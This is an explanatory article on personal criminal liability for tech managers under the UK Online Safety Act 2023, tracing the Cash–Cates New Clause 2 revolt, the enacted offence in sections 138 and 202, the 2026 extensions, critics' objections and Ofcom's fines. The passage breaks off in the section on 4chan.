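# Criminal liability for senior managers under the UK Online Safety Act, and what it implies for AI executives

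## How the January 2023 revolt put jail terms for tech managers into the bill

The Online Safety Act 2023 is the United Kingdom's main law on how internet companies must protect their users. It covers search engines and sites that carry users' posts, such as social media, and is enforced by Ofcom, the communications regulator. Most of its penalties fall on companies, but in some cases a court can also send a company's managers to prison for up to two years. The best known of these personal offences concerns children's safety and stems from a rebellion by Conservative backbenchers in January 2023, while the Act was still a bill. In 2026 Parliament voted on the related subject of rules for AI chatbots, so the rebellion now also matters to people who run AI companies.

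### The bill before the revolt

The government introduced the Online Safety Bill in the House of Commons in March 2022. Clause 11 set out child safety duties for services that children were likely to use. Companies had to take "proportionate measures" to stop children seeing harmful material, and the BBC's *Tech bosses could face jail after Tory MPs revolt on bill* lists age verification, parental controls and removal of content as examples. The clause also contained smaller requirements, such as a duty to write clear terms of service.

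Ofcom could fine a company that broke its duties up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. It could ask a court to block a service that kept defying it. It could also send an information notice, a formal demand that might require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the answer.

Only that named manager could be prosecuted. *The proposal to expand criminal liability for social media managers* (Rowe, 2023) explains that a manager who failed to supply the information risked a fine, and one who falsified it, destroyed it or handed it over in unreadable encrypted form risked up to two years in prison. A manager whose company ignored the child safety duties altogether faced no personal penalty, as long as Ofcom got truthful answers to its questions.

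Ministers had chosen this limit deliberately. Rowe traces the choice to a 2019 government white paper, which suggested criminal sanctions for managers and drew warnings about free speech and the UK's appeal to technology firms. The government then confined the sanctions to information offences. In December 2021 a joint committee of MPs and peers proposed broader liability. Each company would designate a "Safety Controller" at or just below board level, whom prosecutors could charge over repeated and systemic failings that put users at risk of serious harm. The government did not adopt the proposal. On 5 December 2022 the Commons voted down an amendment on managers' liability from the Labour MP Margaret Hodge. Miriam Cates, a Conservative MP first elected in 2019, later told the House that her veteran colleague Sir William (Bill) Cash had sat through that debate and said during the vote that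 he thought the two of them could do it.

### What New Clause 2 said

The rebels' attempt was New Clause 2, whose four short subsections are printed in full in Streetguide's *Online Safety Bill* (2023), a transcript of the Commons debate of 17 January. It made it an offence for a service provider to fail to comply with a "relevant duty", which meant only a duty in clause 11. Under a general rule already in the bill, a company's officers were guilty of the company's offence if they consented to it or connived at it (knowingly let it happen), or if it was attributable to their neglect. New Clause 2 applied that rule to the new offence and extended "officer" to include any senior manager in charge of the activity in question. The maximum sentence was two years in prison, a fine, or both.

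The text covered neglect, so a manager who never knew about a breach could still be guilty if it happened because they had failed to do their job. The text also set no threshold of seriousness. Failure to comply was an offence from the first day, even if no child had come to harm and Ofcom had not first investigated and found against the company.

Press reports and some of the clause's own supporters described an offence rather different from the one in the text. A Reuters story in Inquirer Technology, *Tech bosses could face jail after UK govt backs down* (2023), said the clause would punish failures to protect children from content "such as child abuse and self-harm". But Horten (2023), in *Criminal liability for content harmful to children*, a briefing for the digital-rights campaigners Open Rights Group, pointed out that clause 11 dealt with children's access to harmful content, and that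 the duties to block child sexual abuse material were elsewhere in the bill. Cates acknowledged this in the debate when she said that a later version might "perhaps" tackle such material as well. Andrea Leadsom, a Conservative former minister, told the House that the clause was for a senior manager who knowingly allowed harm that ended in, say, a child's abuse or suicide. Vicky Ford, another Conservative who had signed it, compared the target to a hospital boss who turned a blind eye while staff repeatedly hurt children. Both described managers who knowingly allowed grave harm, but the clause would also have criminalised less serious conduct. This gap probably made the eventual compromise easier to accept, because ministers offered something closer to these speeches than to the text.

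### The revolt

The campaign outside Parliament came mainly from a charity, the National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children (NSPCC). The charity collected 39,797 signatures on an open letter to Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State in charge of the bill, and commissioned a YouGov poll of 2,031 adults in November 2022. NSPCC's *Majority of public want tougher Online Safety Bill* led with two figures that MPs then repeated in the Commons. The first was that 81% agreed the law should make social media and gaming sites appoint a senior manager responsible for preventing harm to children, but that question did not mention prosecution. The second was that 66% favoured prosecuting such a manager after a failure that led to serious harm, but this figure left out everyone who answered "don't know". Of all those asked, 52% thought prosecution appropriate, 27% did not and 21% were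 unsure. Prosecution still had a clear lead, but the question was about serious harm, which New Clause 2 did not require. The NSPCC's request in the open letter was also more modest than the clause, seeking criminal sanctions for "the most egregious systemic failures".

Counts of the rebels vary, mostly because the number was rising. Rowe counted 37 names on the amendment paper of 12 January. A day later, Dawood's *What are the latest amendments to the Online Safety Bill?* put the number of Conservative backers at 43. On 17 January the BBC reported "nearly 50", while Reuters and Wingate's *Rishi Sunak ‘bows to Tory rebels’ over prison sentences* (2023) both gave 50. In the debate that evening, Cash thanked "the 51 MPs who stood firm". The best figure for the final number is 50, give or take one.

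The revolt was more than large enough to defeat the government. Labour had backed managers' liability for months and said it would support the clause. Rishi Sunak, prime minister since October, had a majority of 67, so 34 Conservatives voting with a united opposition could have beaten him. In the first division on the bill that evening, over a different proposal, the government won by 310 to 242, a margin that 35 defectors would have overturned. Reuters noted that a defeat would have been Sunak's first in the Commons. He had already backed down twice in the face of similar revolts, over housing targets and onshore wind farms.

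Donelan negotiated with the rebels over the weekend and published a written statement on Tuesday 17 January, the day of the debate. In return, Cash and Cates dropped their clause. They never formally moved it, so the many accounts that say they withdrew it are right in substance but not procedurally. The only clause the House gave leave to withdraw that evening was Labour's New Clause 1, on users' complaints. The bill then passed its third reading and went to the House of Lords with no new offence in it.

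### The sponsors' case

The rebels' main argument was that large companies could easily absorb fines. Hodge, who supported the clause, said that companies would treat fines as a cost of business. Lia Nici, a Conservative, said they would write the fines into their business plans, and Cates spoke of "deep pockets". Tim Loughton, also a Conservative, mentioned that Facebook's parent company had made $39 billion in profit in 2021. The argument is weak for the maximum fine, ten per cent of worldwide revenue. That would take a third of the annual profit of a company that keeps 30 pence of every pound it earns, which is too much for a board to treat as a routine cost. The argument is stronger for the fines a company might realistically expect, because a regulator may seldom go near the maximum. Shareholders also bear the cost of a fine of any size, whereas a company cannot serve a prison sentence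 on a manager's behalf.

Hodge said that locking up a lot of platform owners was the last thing the supporters wanted, and that the clause was "a tool to transform behaviour". Leadsom also thought prosecutions would be rare. She hoped managers would wake up wondering whether they had done enough for children, as well as whether they would meet their business targets.

Supporters also cited precedent. Cash, a former shadow attorney general, told the House that jail terms for senior managers were "commonplace" across UK legislation. Hodge named health and safety on construction sites, the Bribery Act 2010 and tax evasion. Leadsom was City minister in 2015, when the government introduced possible criminal liability for senior people in finance. Critics warned at the time that nobody would take the riskier posts, and she said those fears had proved unfounded. These examples show that Parliament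 was not doing anything unusual, but not whether personal liability had made those industries behave better. On that question, the sponsors relied on construction.

Cates (2023) wrote in *Make Big Tech managers personally liable for child safety breaches online* that the construction industry saw "a massive drop in accidents and deaths" once individuals became personally liable. She gave no date, figures or other evidence, so the claim is best treated as a plausible analogy. She was most likely referring to section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which makes directors and managers guilty of their company's offence on the same three grounds of consent, connivance and neglect. That section applies to every industry, and it was introduced alongside a new safety regulator, general duties on all employers and powers for inspectors to halt dangerous work. If deaths on building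 sites fell afterwards, any of these changes could be the reason, as could better equipment or a change in the kind of building being done. Prison became available for most health and safety offences only in January 2009, under an Act of 2008, so a fall before then would mainly be evidence for a regime in which convicted managers paid fines. Casualty figures could show that sites became safer under a system that included personal liability, but not how much of the improvement was due to that liability, and they would provide very little evidence about the effect of jail.

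The sponsors cited Ireland in response to the warning that technology firms would leave. Cates argued that Ireland's Online Safety and Media Regulation Act included liability for senior managers, and that most of the big firms still had their EU headquarters there. But the Irish Act had passed only in December 2022, so a month without departures could not show whether such liability would drive firms away. Enders Analysis' *Online Safety Bill* (2023), published a week after the debate, called the Irish regime "not yet established".

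### The government's promise and the Irish model

The Irish Act also differed from New Clause 2 in a way that the sponsors tended to pass over. Leadsom told the House that it created a similar responsibility to the one in their clause, but Rowe's comparison shows that individuals in Ireland get more warning. They become liable for a breach of an online safety code only if the regulator has investigated, imposed a financial penalty on the company and served a written notice, and the company has carried on regardless. The maximum sentence is much heavier than the one Cash and Cates wanted, at ten years in prison, a fine of €500,000, or both.

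The rebels had cited Ireland as proof that such a law could work, so the government could narrow their clause by following the Irish example. Donelan's statement, recorded in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2023), described the Irish offence as failure to comply with a notice to end a contravention. She said the government's amendment would catch senior managers who had "consented or connived in ignoring enforceable requirements, risking serious harm to children", but not those who had acted in good faith, and that the UK would remain attractive to investors. Compared with New Clause 2, the promised amendment also required a prior order from the regulator and a risk of serious harm. It left out neglect, which is nevertheless a ground of liability in the Act as passed.

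Sir Jeremy Wright, a former attorney general who thought New Clause 2 too broad, told the House that the Irish route was preferable because the offence would be easier to prove. A court has to second-guess a balanced judgment when it decides whether a company's measures were "proportionate", but if the charge is defying a notice, it is clear whether Ofcom issued one and what it told the company to do.

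Some of the rebels were uneasy about waiting for the final amendment, which Donelan had said in her statement would come at the end of "ping-pong", when the two Houses send a bill back and forth until they agree on its wording. Priti Patel, a former home secretary, asked to see the text sooner and wanted an assurance that ministers would not dilute it in the Lords. Paul Scully, the junior minister, replied that he could not guarantee the timing but that the government would not dilute its commitment.

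The text came earlier than planned. On 29 June 2023, while the bill was still in the Lords, Global Partners Digital (2023), the human rights group that had published Rowe's briefing, described the agreed wording. Managers would face prosecution only as a last resort, after their company had ignored a confirmation decision, which is Ofcom's formal finding that the company has broken a duty. The group had urged Parliament to reject the original proposal but said it was "at least pleased" with the clearer limits. On 30 June the government announced that executives would be personally responsible for child safety on their platforms, without mentioning that the company must first have ignored a confirmation decision. *UK tightens online safety bill again as it nears final approval* (Daily Maverick, 2023) reports that a request for details got no reply. The Lords finished with the bill on 6 September,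 according to the website of the Conservative MP Alberto Costa. When it returned to the Commons, Cash thanked the government.

The bill received Royal Assent on 26 October 2023. Parliament never voted on New Clause 2, the Cash–Cates amendment, although it is often reported to have become law that day. The Act instead contains the government's replacement offence, which applies when a company disobeys a decision by Ofcom. Under New Clause 2, the company and its managers could have been put on trial before Ofcom had made any decision.

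## How the enacted offence works, from safety duty to prosecution

The replacement offence is in section 138 of the Online Safety Act 2023, in force since 10 January 2024. A company commits it by disobeying certain orders from Ofcom "without reasonable excuse". Section 138 does not mention directors or managers, who become liable through section 202, the general rule on officers' consent, connivance and neglect that New Clause 2 had also relied on. To hold an individual liable, a prosecutor must therefore first prove that the company committed the offence, and the company cannot commit it until Ofcom has completed a formal procedure.

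### The duties that count

Section 138(1) covers orders about four duties, two of which are in section 12(3) and apply to services that carry users' posts. The law firm RPC's guide *Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act* explains that a platform must prevent children of any age from encountering pornography or content that promotes suicide, self-injury or eating disorders. It must also protect children in vulnerable age groups from other harmful content. Both duties require proportionate systems, so a platform has not necessarily broken them if a harmful video reaches a child.

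The other two are in section 81 and apply to services that publish their own pornography. One requires age checks and the other a written record of how those checks work. Section 138 has covered them only since 17 January 2025.

The list omits the rest of section 12, including the duty to write clear terms of service, which Jeremy Wright raised in one of his objections to New Clause 2. It also omits section 11, on assessing risks to children, and section 29, which contains the child safety duties of search engines. Ofcom could fine a search engine that defied it over section 29, but nobody could prosecute the company or its managers under section 138(1).

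Section 138(3) adds orders about child sexual exploitation and abuse, which New Clause 2 did not cover. Ofcom must label these orders in its decision so that the company knows which orders carry criminal liability.

### From a breach to a confirmation decision

Breaching a safety duty is not in itself a crime. Under section 130 of the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom begins by issuing a provisional notice, which it can do only if it has "reasonable grounds for believing" that the company has broken a duty. The notice must identify the duty and give Ofcom's reasons. It may also propose a fine and list the steps Ofcom thinks the company needs to take. The company then has a set period to reply and send evidence.

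When that period ends, Ofcom can drop the case or issue a confirmation decision. To issue one, Ofcom must be "satisfied" that the company broke the duty, a higher standard than reasonable grounds. The decision can require the company to take steps, impose a fine, or do both or neither. The section 138 offence covers only the required steps, so a company that refuses to pay the fine does not commit it.

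Ofcom's order must set out each step the company has to take, Ofcom's reasons, a reasonable deadline, the company's right of appeal and the consequences of disobeying. The steps can apply only to the service in the UK or as it affects UK users. If Ofcom orders a platform to scan users' posts, the order can cover only posts that users have shared publicly. A manager therefore cannot go to prison under section 138 for the company's refusal to scan private messages.

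Wright had expected defiance of an order to be easier to prove than a breach of duty, but how much easier will depend on how the order is worded. A court could easily check whether a company had introduced a named type of age check by 1 March, but if the order were to make a recommendation system safer, the court would still have to judge whether the company had done enough.

### Defiance and prosecution

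The company commits the offence if it misses the deadline without a reasonable excuse. The Act does not define "reasonable excuse", so the courts will have to decide whether, for example, a supplier's delay counts.

Ofcom can also respond to defiance by seeking an injunction, imposing a further fine under section 139, or asking a court to restrict or block the service. Section 200 of the Online Safety Act 2023 bars a prosecution of the company once Ofcom has imposed the further fine or a court has made a restriction order over the same failure. Ofcom also cannot impose that fine while a prosecution is under way or after a conviction. A fine in the original confirmation decision does not bar a prosecution, because it punishes the earlier breach.

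It is less clear whether section 200 protects officers. It bars proceedings against "the person" whom Ofcom fined, which will normally be the company. Under section 199, once Ofcom has fined a company for an information offence, nobody can prosecute the named senior manager for failing to prevent it. Section 200 has no equivalent provision. Read literally, it would let Ofcom fine the company again and still leave its chief executive open to prosecution. A defendant would almost certainly argue that Parliament cannot have intended this.

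Neither section 138 nor the supplementary sections, 199 to 203, name a prosecutor or require anyone's consent to a prosecution. Parliament does impose such a condition for some offences. Under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, for example, prosecuting the new offence of possessing pornographic images of strangulation requires the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. For section 138 the ordinary rules apply, so in England and Wales the Crown Prosecution Service would normally bring the case. Today's Family Lawyer's *Online Safety Act* reports that an official circular told the police and other public authorities about the offence. A prosecutor would probably depend on Ofcom for most of the evidence.

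The maximum sentence in the Crown Court is two years in prison, a fine, or both. Lower limits apply to less serious cases in the magistrates' courts. A company can only be fined, so the prison term applies only to individuals.

### How an officer becomes liable

Under section 202, the prosecution must prove that the company committed the offence and that the officer consented to it, connived at it or caused it by neglect. The section does not require a court to have convicted the company first.

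The enacted offence covers neglect, which Michelle Donelan's promise had left out, because section 202 applies to almost every offence in the Act and section 138 makes no exception. Section 138 also omits her condition that managers had risked serious harm to children. The offence is therefore harsher on managers than her statement suggested, although it keeps the most important safeguard, the need for a prior decision by Ofcom.

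An "officer" is a director, manager, associate, secretary or similar officer, or anyone purporting to act as one. The rule extends to companies incorporated abroad. RPC calls the definition "very wide" and warns that directors could face prison even if they were not directly responsible for moderating content or answering Ofcom. That is possible, but a job title alone is not enough, because neglect means failing to do something the officer had a duty to do. "Manager" may also cover only people with real power over company policy. The Court of Appeal read similar words in a fire safety statute that way in *R v Boal* (1992), and quashed the conviction of a bookshop's assistant general manager.

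### The information offences

Section 110 of the Online Safety Act 2023 contains the separate liability of named senior managers that was in the bill before the revolt. It also began on 10 January 2024. If a company commits an information offence, the manager it named in its answer to Ofcom is also guilty if they "failed to take all reasonable steps" to prevent it. There are four such offences:

- failing to comply with the notice
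- knowingly or recklessly giving false information
- deliberately handing over encrypted information that Ofcom cannot read
- deliberately suppressing, destroying or altering information

Section 110 is more demanding than section 202, because the named manager has to do everything reasonable to prevent the offence. The company also names the person who will answer for a failure in advance, whereas under section 202 investigators have to work out afterwards which officers were at fault. An officer the company did not name can still be guilty of an information offence through section 202.

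Named managers have three defences. A manager charged over a failure to comply can show that they had been in a senior post too briefly after the notice to do anything about it. A manager charged with any of the other three offences can show that they were not a senior manager when the act took place. A manager charged with any of the four can show that they did not know the company had named them. Under section 201, once there is enough evidence to raise one of these defences, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Section 201 does not apply to "reasonable excuse" in section 138, and the Act has no other rule on who must prove or disprove that.

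Under section 199, a prosecution for failing to comply with an information notice can also begin only after the company has failed to comply with a confirmation decision from Ofcom. That condition does not apply to falsifying, encrypting or destroying information. A manager can therefore face trial over the destruction of a document without any prior decision from Ofcom, while a trial over a failure to protect children requires one.

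### How the offence differs from New Clause 2

| | New Clause 2 | Sections 138 and 202 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The company breaks a duty | The company defies an order in a confirmation decision |
| Duties covered | Everything in clause 11 | Four listed duties, plus orders on child sexual exploitation and abuse |
| Excuse for the company | None in the text | Reasonable excuse |
| Officer's fault | Consent, connivance or neglect | Consent, connivance or neglect |
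| People covered | Officers, plus senior managers in charge of the activity | Directors, managers, associates, secretaries and similar officers |
| Maximum sentence | Two years in prison, a fine, or both | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |

The main change from New Clause 2 is what triggers liability. The trade association techUK had complained that the clause would create liability "without any specific escalation process", and the enacted offence includes one. The fault required of an officer and the maximum sentence did not change. The change in who is covered could matter to someone like a head of child safety who sits below the board. New Clause 2 would probably have covered that person as a senior manager, but under section 202 their lawyers could rely on *Boal* to argue that they were not a "manager".

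### A worked example

Suppose a video platform keeps recommending self-harm videos to 13-year-olds. In March its safety director warns the chief executive by email, and the chief executive decides a fix would cost too much.

The company has probably broken section 12(3), and Ofcom could fine it, but so far nobody has committed an offence under section 138. Although the chief executive knowingly let the breach continue, section 202 makes officers guilty only of an offence that their company has committed. Under New Clause 2, the company would already have committed an offence, and the email would be strong evidence that the chief executive had connived at it.

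In June Ofcom sends an information notice asking for internal warnings about self-harm content, and the company names the safety director as the responsible senior manager. The company commits no offence if it answers honestly. But if the chief executive deletes the email to keep it from Ofcom, the company commits an information offence, and the chief executive can be guilty of it under section 202. Even though the safety director gave the warning, they can also be liable unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent the deletion.

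Ofcom issues a provisional notice in September. The company replies that its systems are proportionate, but Ofcom is not persuaded. In December it issues a confirmation decision that fines the company and orders it to introduce age checks and stop recommending the videos to children by 31 March. There is still no offence under section 138. If the company meets the deadline, it still has to pay the fine, but nobody can be guilty under section 138 of what happened before then, even if a child came to serious harm.

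If the deadline passes and the company has done nothing, it commits the offence unless it has a reasonable excuse. The case against the chief executive depends mostly on what they did after December. A chief executive who told the engineers to ignore the order would have consented to the offence. One who learned that the work had stopped and let the deadline pass would have connived in it, and one who never checked on progress might be guilty of neglect. The March email is now only supporting evidence. It would make it hard for the chief executive to claim they had not understood the problem, but it does not show what they did about Ofcom's order.

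The safety director's liability also depends on what happened in those months. If the director asked for engineers and the chief executive refused, it is hard to see any neglect by the director. If the chief executive left the work to the director, who did not start it, the director could be guilty, provided the court accepted that they were an officer.

### The 2026 offence on intimate images

Section 100 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which came into force on 29 June 2026, extended this model to intimate images shared without the subject's consent. Platforms must run proportionate systems designed to take down such an image as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 48 hours at most, after the person shown in it or someone acting for them reports it. The duty also covers other copies that the platform identifies. It does not apply if the platform considers that the content is not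 such an image or that the person had no standing to report it. Search engines have a similar duty to stop users from finding the image.

*Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, explains that the offence connected with the 48-hour duty is failing to comply with a confirmation decision. Ofcom has to follow the same procedure as for child safety and label the relevant step an "intimate image content requirement". The company commits an offence only if it then fails to take that step without a reasonable excuse. The briefing's opening summary mentions only the duty and "personal criminal liability for those who fail to comply", so a reader could easily conclude that an executive risks prison whenever the company misses the 48 hours.

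Section 100 inserts the new offence into section 138 of the 2023 Act as subsection (3A). It does not mention executives, but section 202 already makes officers liable for section 138 offences committed with their consent or connivance, or through their neglect. They face the same two-year maximum.

The new offence is broader than the one on child safety because it protects adults, covers search engines, and applies to orders about the 48-hour rule and several other duties on intimate images. Wright had already doubted the logic of limiting criminal liability to child safety in a Commons speech in January 2023, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament. He said that some breaches of the duties on illegal content might deserve it too.

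Section 99 of the 2026 Act, also in force since 29 June 2026, makes executives liable without any involvement from Ofcom. It covers tools made to create fake intimate images of people. If a company commits the offence, a director or manager who consented to it or connived in it is also guilty. Neglect is not enough, so Parliament required more personal fault for an offence that doesn't depend on a regulator's warning.

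### The 2026 rule that makes companies liable for managers

Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which took effect on the same day, makes an organisation guilty of a crime that a senior manager commits while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. This is the reverse of section 202 of the 2023 Act, which extends a company's offence to individuals, so section 250 adds nothing to an executive's own risk of prison.

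Prosecutors long found it difficult to convict large companies. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that they generally had to show that the company's "directing mind and will", in practice a board member, had committed the crime. Parliament relaxed the test for economic crimes such as fraud and bribery in December 2023, and section 250 now applies the looser test to every offence. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, which can include people well below the board. Having good compliance procedures is not a defence for the company. In May 2026 Slaughter and May noted that prosecutors had not yet brought a case under the 2023 version.

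Section 250 will rarely matter for the section 138 offence, because only the recipient of a confirmation decision can commit that offence directly, and the recipient will normally be the company. It is more relevant to crimes that a manager commits personally. CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) gives the example of a senior manager who perverts the course of justice by destroying documents relevant to a regulator's investigation. Under section 250, the company could now be prosecuted for that crime as well.

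## The objections, the replies and the enforcement record

Civil liberties groups and industry analysts wrote most of their objections in January and February 2023, when New Clause 2 was the only text available. Some became much weaker once liability depended on defying an order from Ofcom, but others apply almost as well to the enacted offence.

### Lawful speech

Before the debate of 17 January, ARTICLE 19 (2023), which campaigns for free expression, urged MPs to reject the clause. It expected platforms to remove anything controversial that a child might see, because their managers would want to avoid criminal charges. The incentives supported this prediction, since a manager could go to prison if the platform left too much up but not if it took too much down.

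Rowe, writing for Global Partners Digital, added that the mistakes would affect marginalised users most, because platforms already wrongly remove their posts more often than other people's. She also cited UN experts who in 2019 had criticised an Australian law that threatened platform staff with prison over violent videos. The experts argued that judging a post in context takes time, and that a threat of prison pushes companies to delete first. Paul Scully, the junior minister on the bill, had given a Commons committee a similar warning in December 2022, saying that executives might take an "over-zealous approach to content take-down for fear of imprisonment".

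The best reply is that the enacted offence has a different trigger. A manager who decides to leave a post up risks nothing under section 138 unless Ofcom has already ordered the company to act on it, and such an order would normally concern a system, such as age checks, rather than a single post. Some incentive to over-remove remains once an order exists. A platform ordered to stop recommending self-harm videos to children might also demote videos about recovery, to be safe. But most of the pressure to remove too much now probably comes from the safety duties themselves and the fines that enforce them. The lawyer Graham Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, lists over-removal among the critics' complaints about the Act as a whole.

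Rowe also predicted that platforms would put age checks in front of material that adults may lawfully see. Age checks have spread. Ofcom's *Children’s Online Experiences* (2026) found that 51% of children with social media profiles said a service had asked them to prove their age, up from 41% before the child safety duties began. Of those asked, 28% had encountered a face scan or similar age estimation, up from 5%. But Ofcom expects the riskiest services to check ages, so they would have had to do so even without the threat of prison.

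### Vagueness

Criminal law has to let people work out in advance what is forbidden. ARTICLE 19 argued that New Clause 2 failed this test because ministers, not Parliament, would define the content that children must not see. Rowe thought the problem went further, since the duties also covered content that no minister had listed but a company's own risk assessment had flagged. Scully had also told the committee that a criminal offence needs "a precise statement of the prohibited behaviour", whereas the bill was flexible by design.

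Most of this objection does not apply to the offence as enacted. Parliament wrote the main categories of harmful content into the Act, and the company has to obey an order that sets out specific steps. Rowe had doubted that the Irish model would work in Britain, because Irish managers are liable for breaches of a detailed code and the British duties were much looser. Parliament avoided this problem by making it a crime to disobey the order rather than to breach the duty.

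The objection still holds in two respects, because Ofcom could word an order loosely and the list of harmful content can grow. In October 2026 Ofcom recommended adding content that stigmatises body types and content about depression. ARTICLE 19 also complained that a manager could be guilty through "any neglect", without criminal intent, and that is still true. It matters less than it did, because a manager can more easily know that they are neglecting an order with a deadline than a general duty to be proportionate.

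If the government insisted on a new offence, Rowe wanted managers to be liable only where the content was illegal, a child had come to significant harm, and the managers had persistently ignored clear directions from Ofcom after it had tried all its other powers. Parliament adopted only part of the last condition. Ofcom must give a direction, but it does not have to try all its other powers first, and one missed deadline is enough.

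### The comparison with other countries

Rowe compared New Clause 2 with laws in Australia, Ireland and New Zealand. She asked whether the authorities had to try other measures first, whether an independent body defined the offence, and whether the offence covered a clear category of harm. New Clause 2 failed all three tests. The last row of this table applies the same tests to the offence that Parliament passed.

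| | Other measures first? | Independent body involved? | Clear category of harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (2019) | No | Yes | Yes |
| New Zealand (2015) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ireland (2022) | Yes | Yes | In part |
| New Clause 2 | No | No | No |
| Sections 138 and 202 | Yes | Yes | In part |

The Australian law makes it a crime for a hosting service not to remove "abhorrent violent material" quickly. An individual faces up to three years in prison, and a company faces a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover. The law is harsher than the British one in that it doesn't require a prior order, but it covers much less material.

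New Zealand's law is closer in structure to section 138. A website host commits an offence if it disobeys a court order, for example to take down a post or identify a user, and an individual can get six months in prison. The important difference is that a judge makes the order in New Zealand. A UN expert whom Rowe quotes recommended in 2018 that states restrict content only on the order of an independent court. Ofcom is independent of ministers, and companies can appeal against its decisions, but it is a regulator rather than a court, so the enacted offence does not meet that standard.

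### Whether repressive governments would copy it

The campaigners also worried about the example Britain would set. In Open Rights Group's *Online Safety Bill a threat to human rights warn campaigners*, a lawyer for ARTICLE 19, speaking about the bill in general, said that other states could copy its flawed approach. Rowe applied the argument to managers and pointed to "hostage-taking" laws in Turkey and Russia that require platforms to keep offices or staff in the country. When Google refused to remove an opposition politician's app, Russia's communications regulator reportedly threatened one of the company's executives with prison.

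Turkey passed its law in 2020 and Russia in 2021, so neither needed a British example. But a British offence could still make it harder for British ministers to object to such laws. Changing what triggers the offence doesn't remove that difficulty, because the Russian case also involved an executive facing prison after the company defied a regulator's order, which is how section 138 works. The two differ in the content of the orders and the independence of the regulator and the courts, but a government citing the British law could easily leave those differences out.

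### The financial-services precedent

The rebels' best domestic precedent was banking, where Andrea Leadsom had seen critics fear a shortage of managers that never happened. Enders Analysis, a media research firm, called the precedents for New Clause 2, including banking, "faulty". It was probably right, because banking law treats prison separately from managers' everyday accountability.

After the 2008 financial crisis Parliament created a criminal offence for senior bankers, which took effect in March 2016 and carries up to seven years in prison. It applies only if a manager's decision causes the bank to fail. The manager must have known of that risk, and their conduct must have fallen far below what anyone could reasonably expect. Prosecutors have apparently never used it.

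The regime bankers deal with day to day is civil. Regulators approve senior managers before they take up their posts, and each manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If something goes wrong in a manager's area and they had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it, the regulator can fine them or ban them from the industry. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined a former chief information officer of TSB £81,620 for his part in a failed computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts.

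New Clause 2 would have combined the wide reach of the civil regime with the prison terms of the criminal one. Leadsom's experience suggests that people will still take senior jobs under personal accountability, but it isn't evidence that they would if any breach of a broad duty could mean jail. The enacted offence is narrower, and the case for it doesn't depend on the banking comparison. But the Online Safety Act has no equivalent of the civil regime, so Ofcom can do little about a careless manager whose company eventually obeys its orders.

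Enders also thought the offence "practically unworkable" and at odds with the rest of the bill. Jeremy Wright argued that courts would struggle to judge whether a company's measures were proportionate. If that was also Enders's reason, the objection applies much more to New Clause 2 than to section 138.

### Investment, staff and smaller firms

Rowe repeated the warning from 2019 that personal liability would put technology firms off Britain. Miriam Cates had pointed to the firms that stayed in Ireland, but the law there was then only weeks old. There is now a little British evidence. Sir Ian Cheshire, Ofcom's chair, told MPs in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026) that Meta had sued Ofcom three times and that lawyers for Meta, TikTok and X were in court against it that week. These companies evidently think the British market is worth the litigation.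 This evidence doesn't show whether firms decided against investing in Britain or managers turned down jobs in London.

Rowe and ARTICLE 19 were more worried about small firms, which cannot afford much legal advice or pay someone enough to accept the risk of prison. Smith cites a government estimate that the Act would cover 25,000 British providers, 80% of them with fewer than ten employees. The enacted offence threatens them much less than New Clause 2 did, because Ofcom's procedure gives a small forum time to comply before anyone is at risk. Some small services have left the UK anyway. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a law firm's log of developments, records that several high-risk services blocked British users in 2026 after Ofcom contacted them about intimate images. Their owners may have wanted to avoid fines, the cost of compliance or prison, but the record doesn't show which.

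### Fines, and who pays them

The sponsors had argued that fines would not deter companies. By 6 October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth a little over £7 million in total, according to a letter from Oliver Griffiths, its group director for online safety, to a House of Lords committee. Only two of the providers had paid, for a combined £135,000, less than 2% of the total.

The average fine was roughly £230,000, but amounts varied widely. In late 2025 Ofcom fined AVS, which runs pornography sites, £1 million, and Slaughter and May cited the case as proof that Ofcom would enforce its rules on age checks. In September 2026 Ofcom fined the provider of another pornography site, Xgroovy, £700,000 for lacking effective age checks and £30,000 for failing to answer an information request on time. A third pornography provider, First Time Videos, was fined £80,000 and paid it.

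Griffiths explained that Ofcom had started with small services, most of them based abroad, that posed particular risks. If a company has assets in the UK, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send in bailiffs. If it has none, Ofcom has to find the company's owners and hope that a foreign court will recognise the British judgment. Some providers have deliberately set themselves up in places where company registers reveal very little. Griffiths expects larger firms to pay.

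The sponsors argued that fines can be weak because rich companies could treat them as a business expense. The record supports their conclusion for a different reason, which is that most of these providers have not paid at all. It does not yet show how a company as large as Meta would respond to a fine close to 10% of its revenue.

The threat of prison does not solve the problem of unpaid fines either, because refusing to pay is not an offence under section 138. A provider can also avoid the offence by blocking UK users, since doing so probably complies with any order. Reed Smith reports that Xgroovy introduced age checks and then blocked British visitors, and that First Time Videos blocked them too. Ofcom cannot currently ask a court for a blocking order merely because a fine is unpaid, and Griffiths suggested that Parliament change this. He did not ask for wider criminal liability, though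 the committee had asked him only about blocking and similar measures.

### 4chan and the limits of British law

The case of 4chan, an anonymous American message board, shows how little Ofcom can do about a provider that refuses to cooperate. In 2025 Ofcom demanded 4chan's assessment of the risks from illegal content and details of its worldwide revenue. 4chan did not answer, and in October Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. 4chan's lawyers said it would not pay. It had already sued Ofcom in a US federal court, arguing that a British regulator had no authority over an American company and that Ofcom's demands violated the First Amendment.

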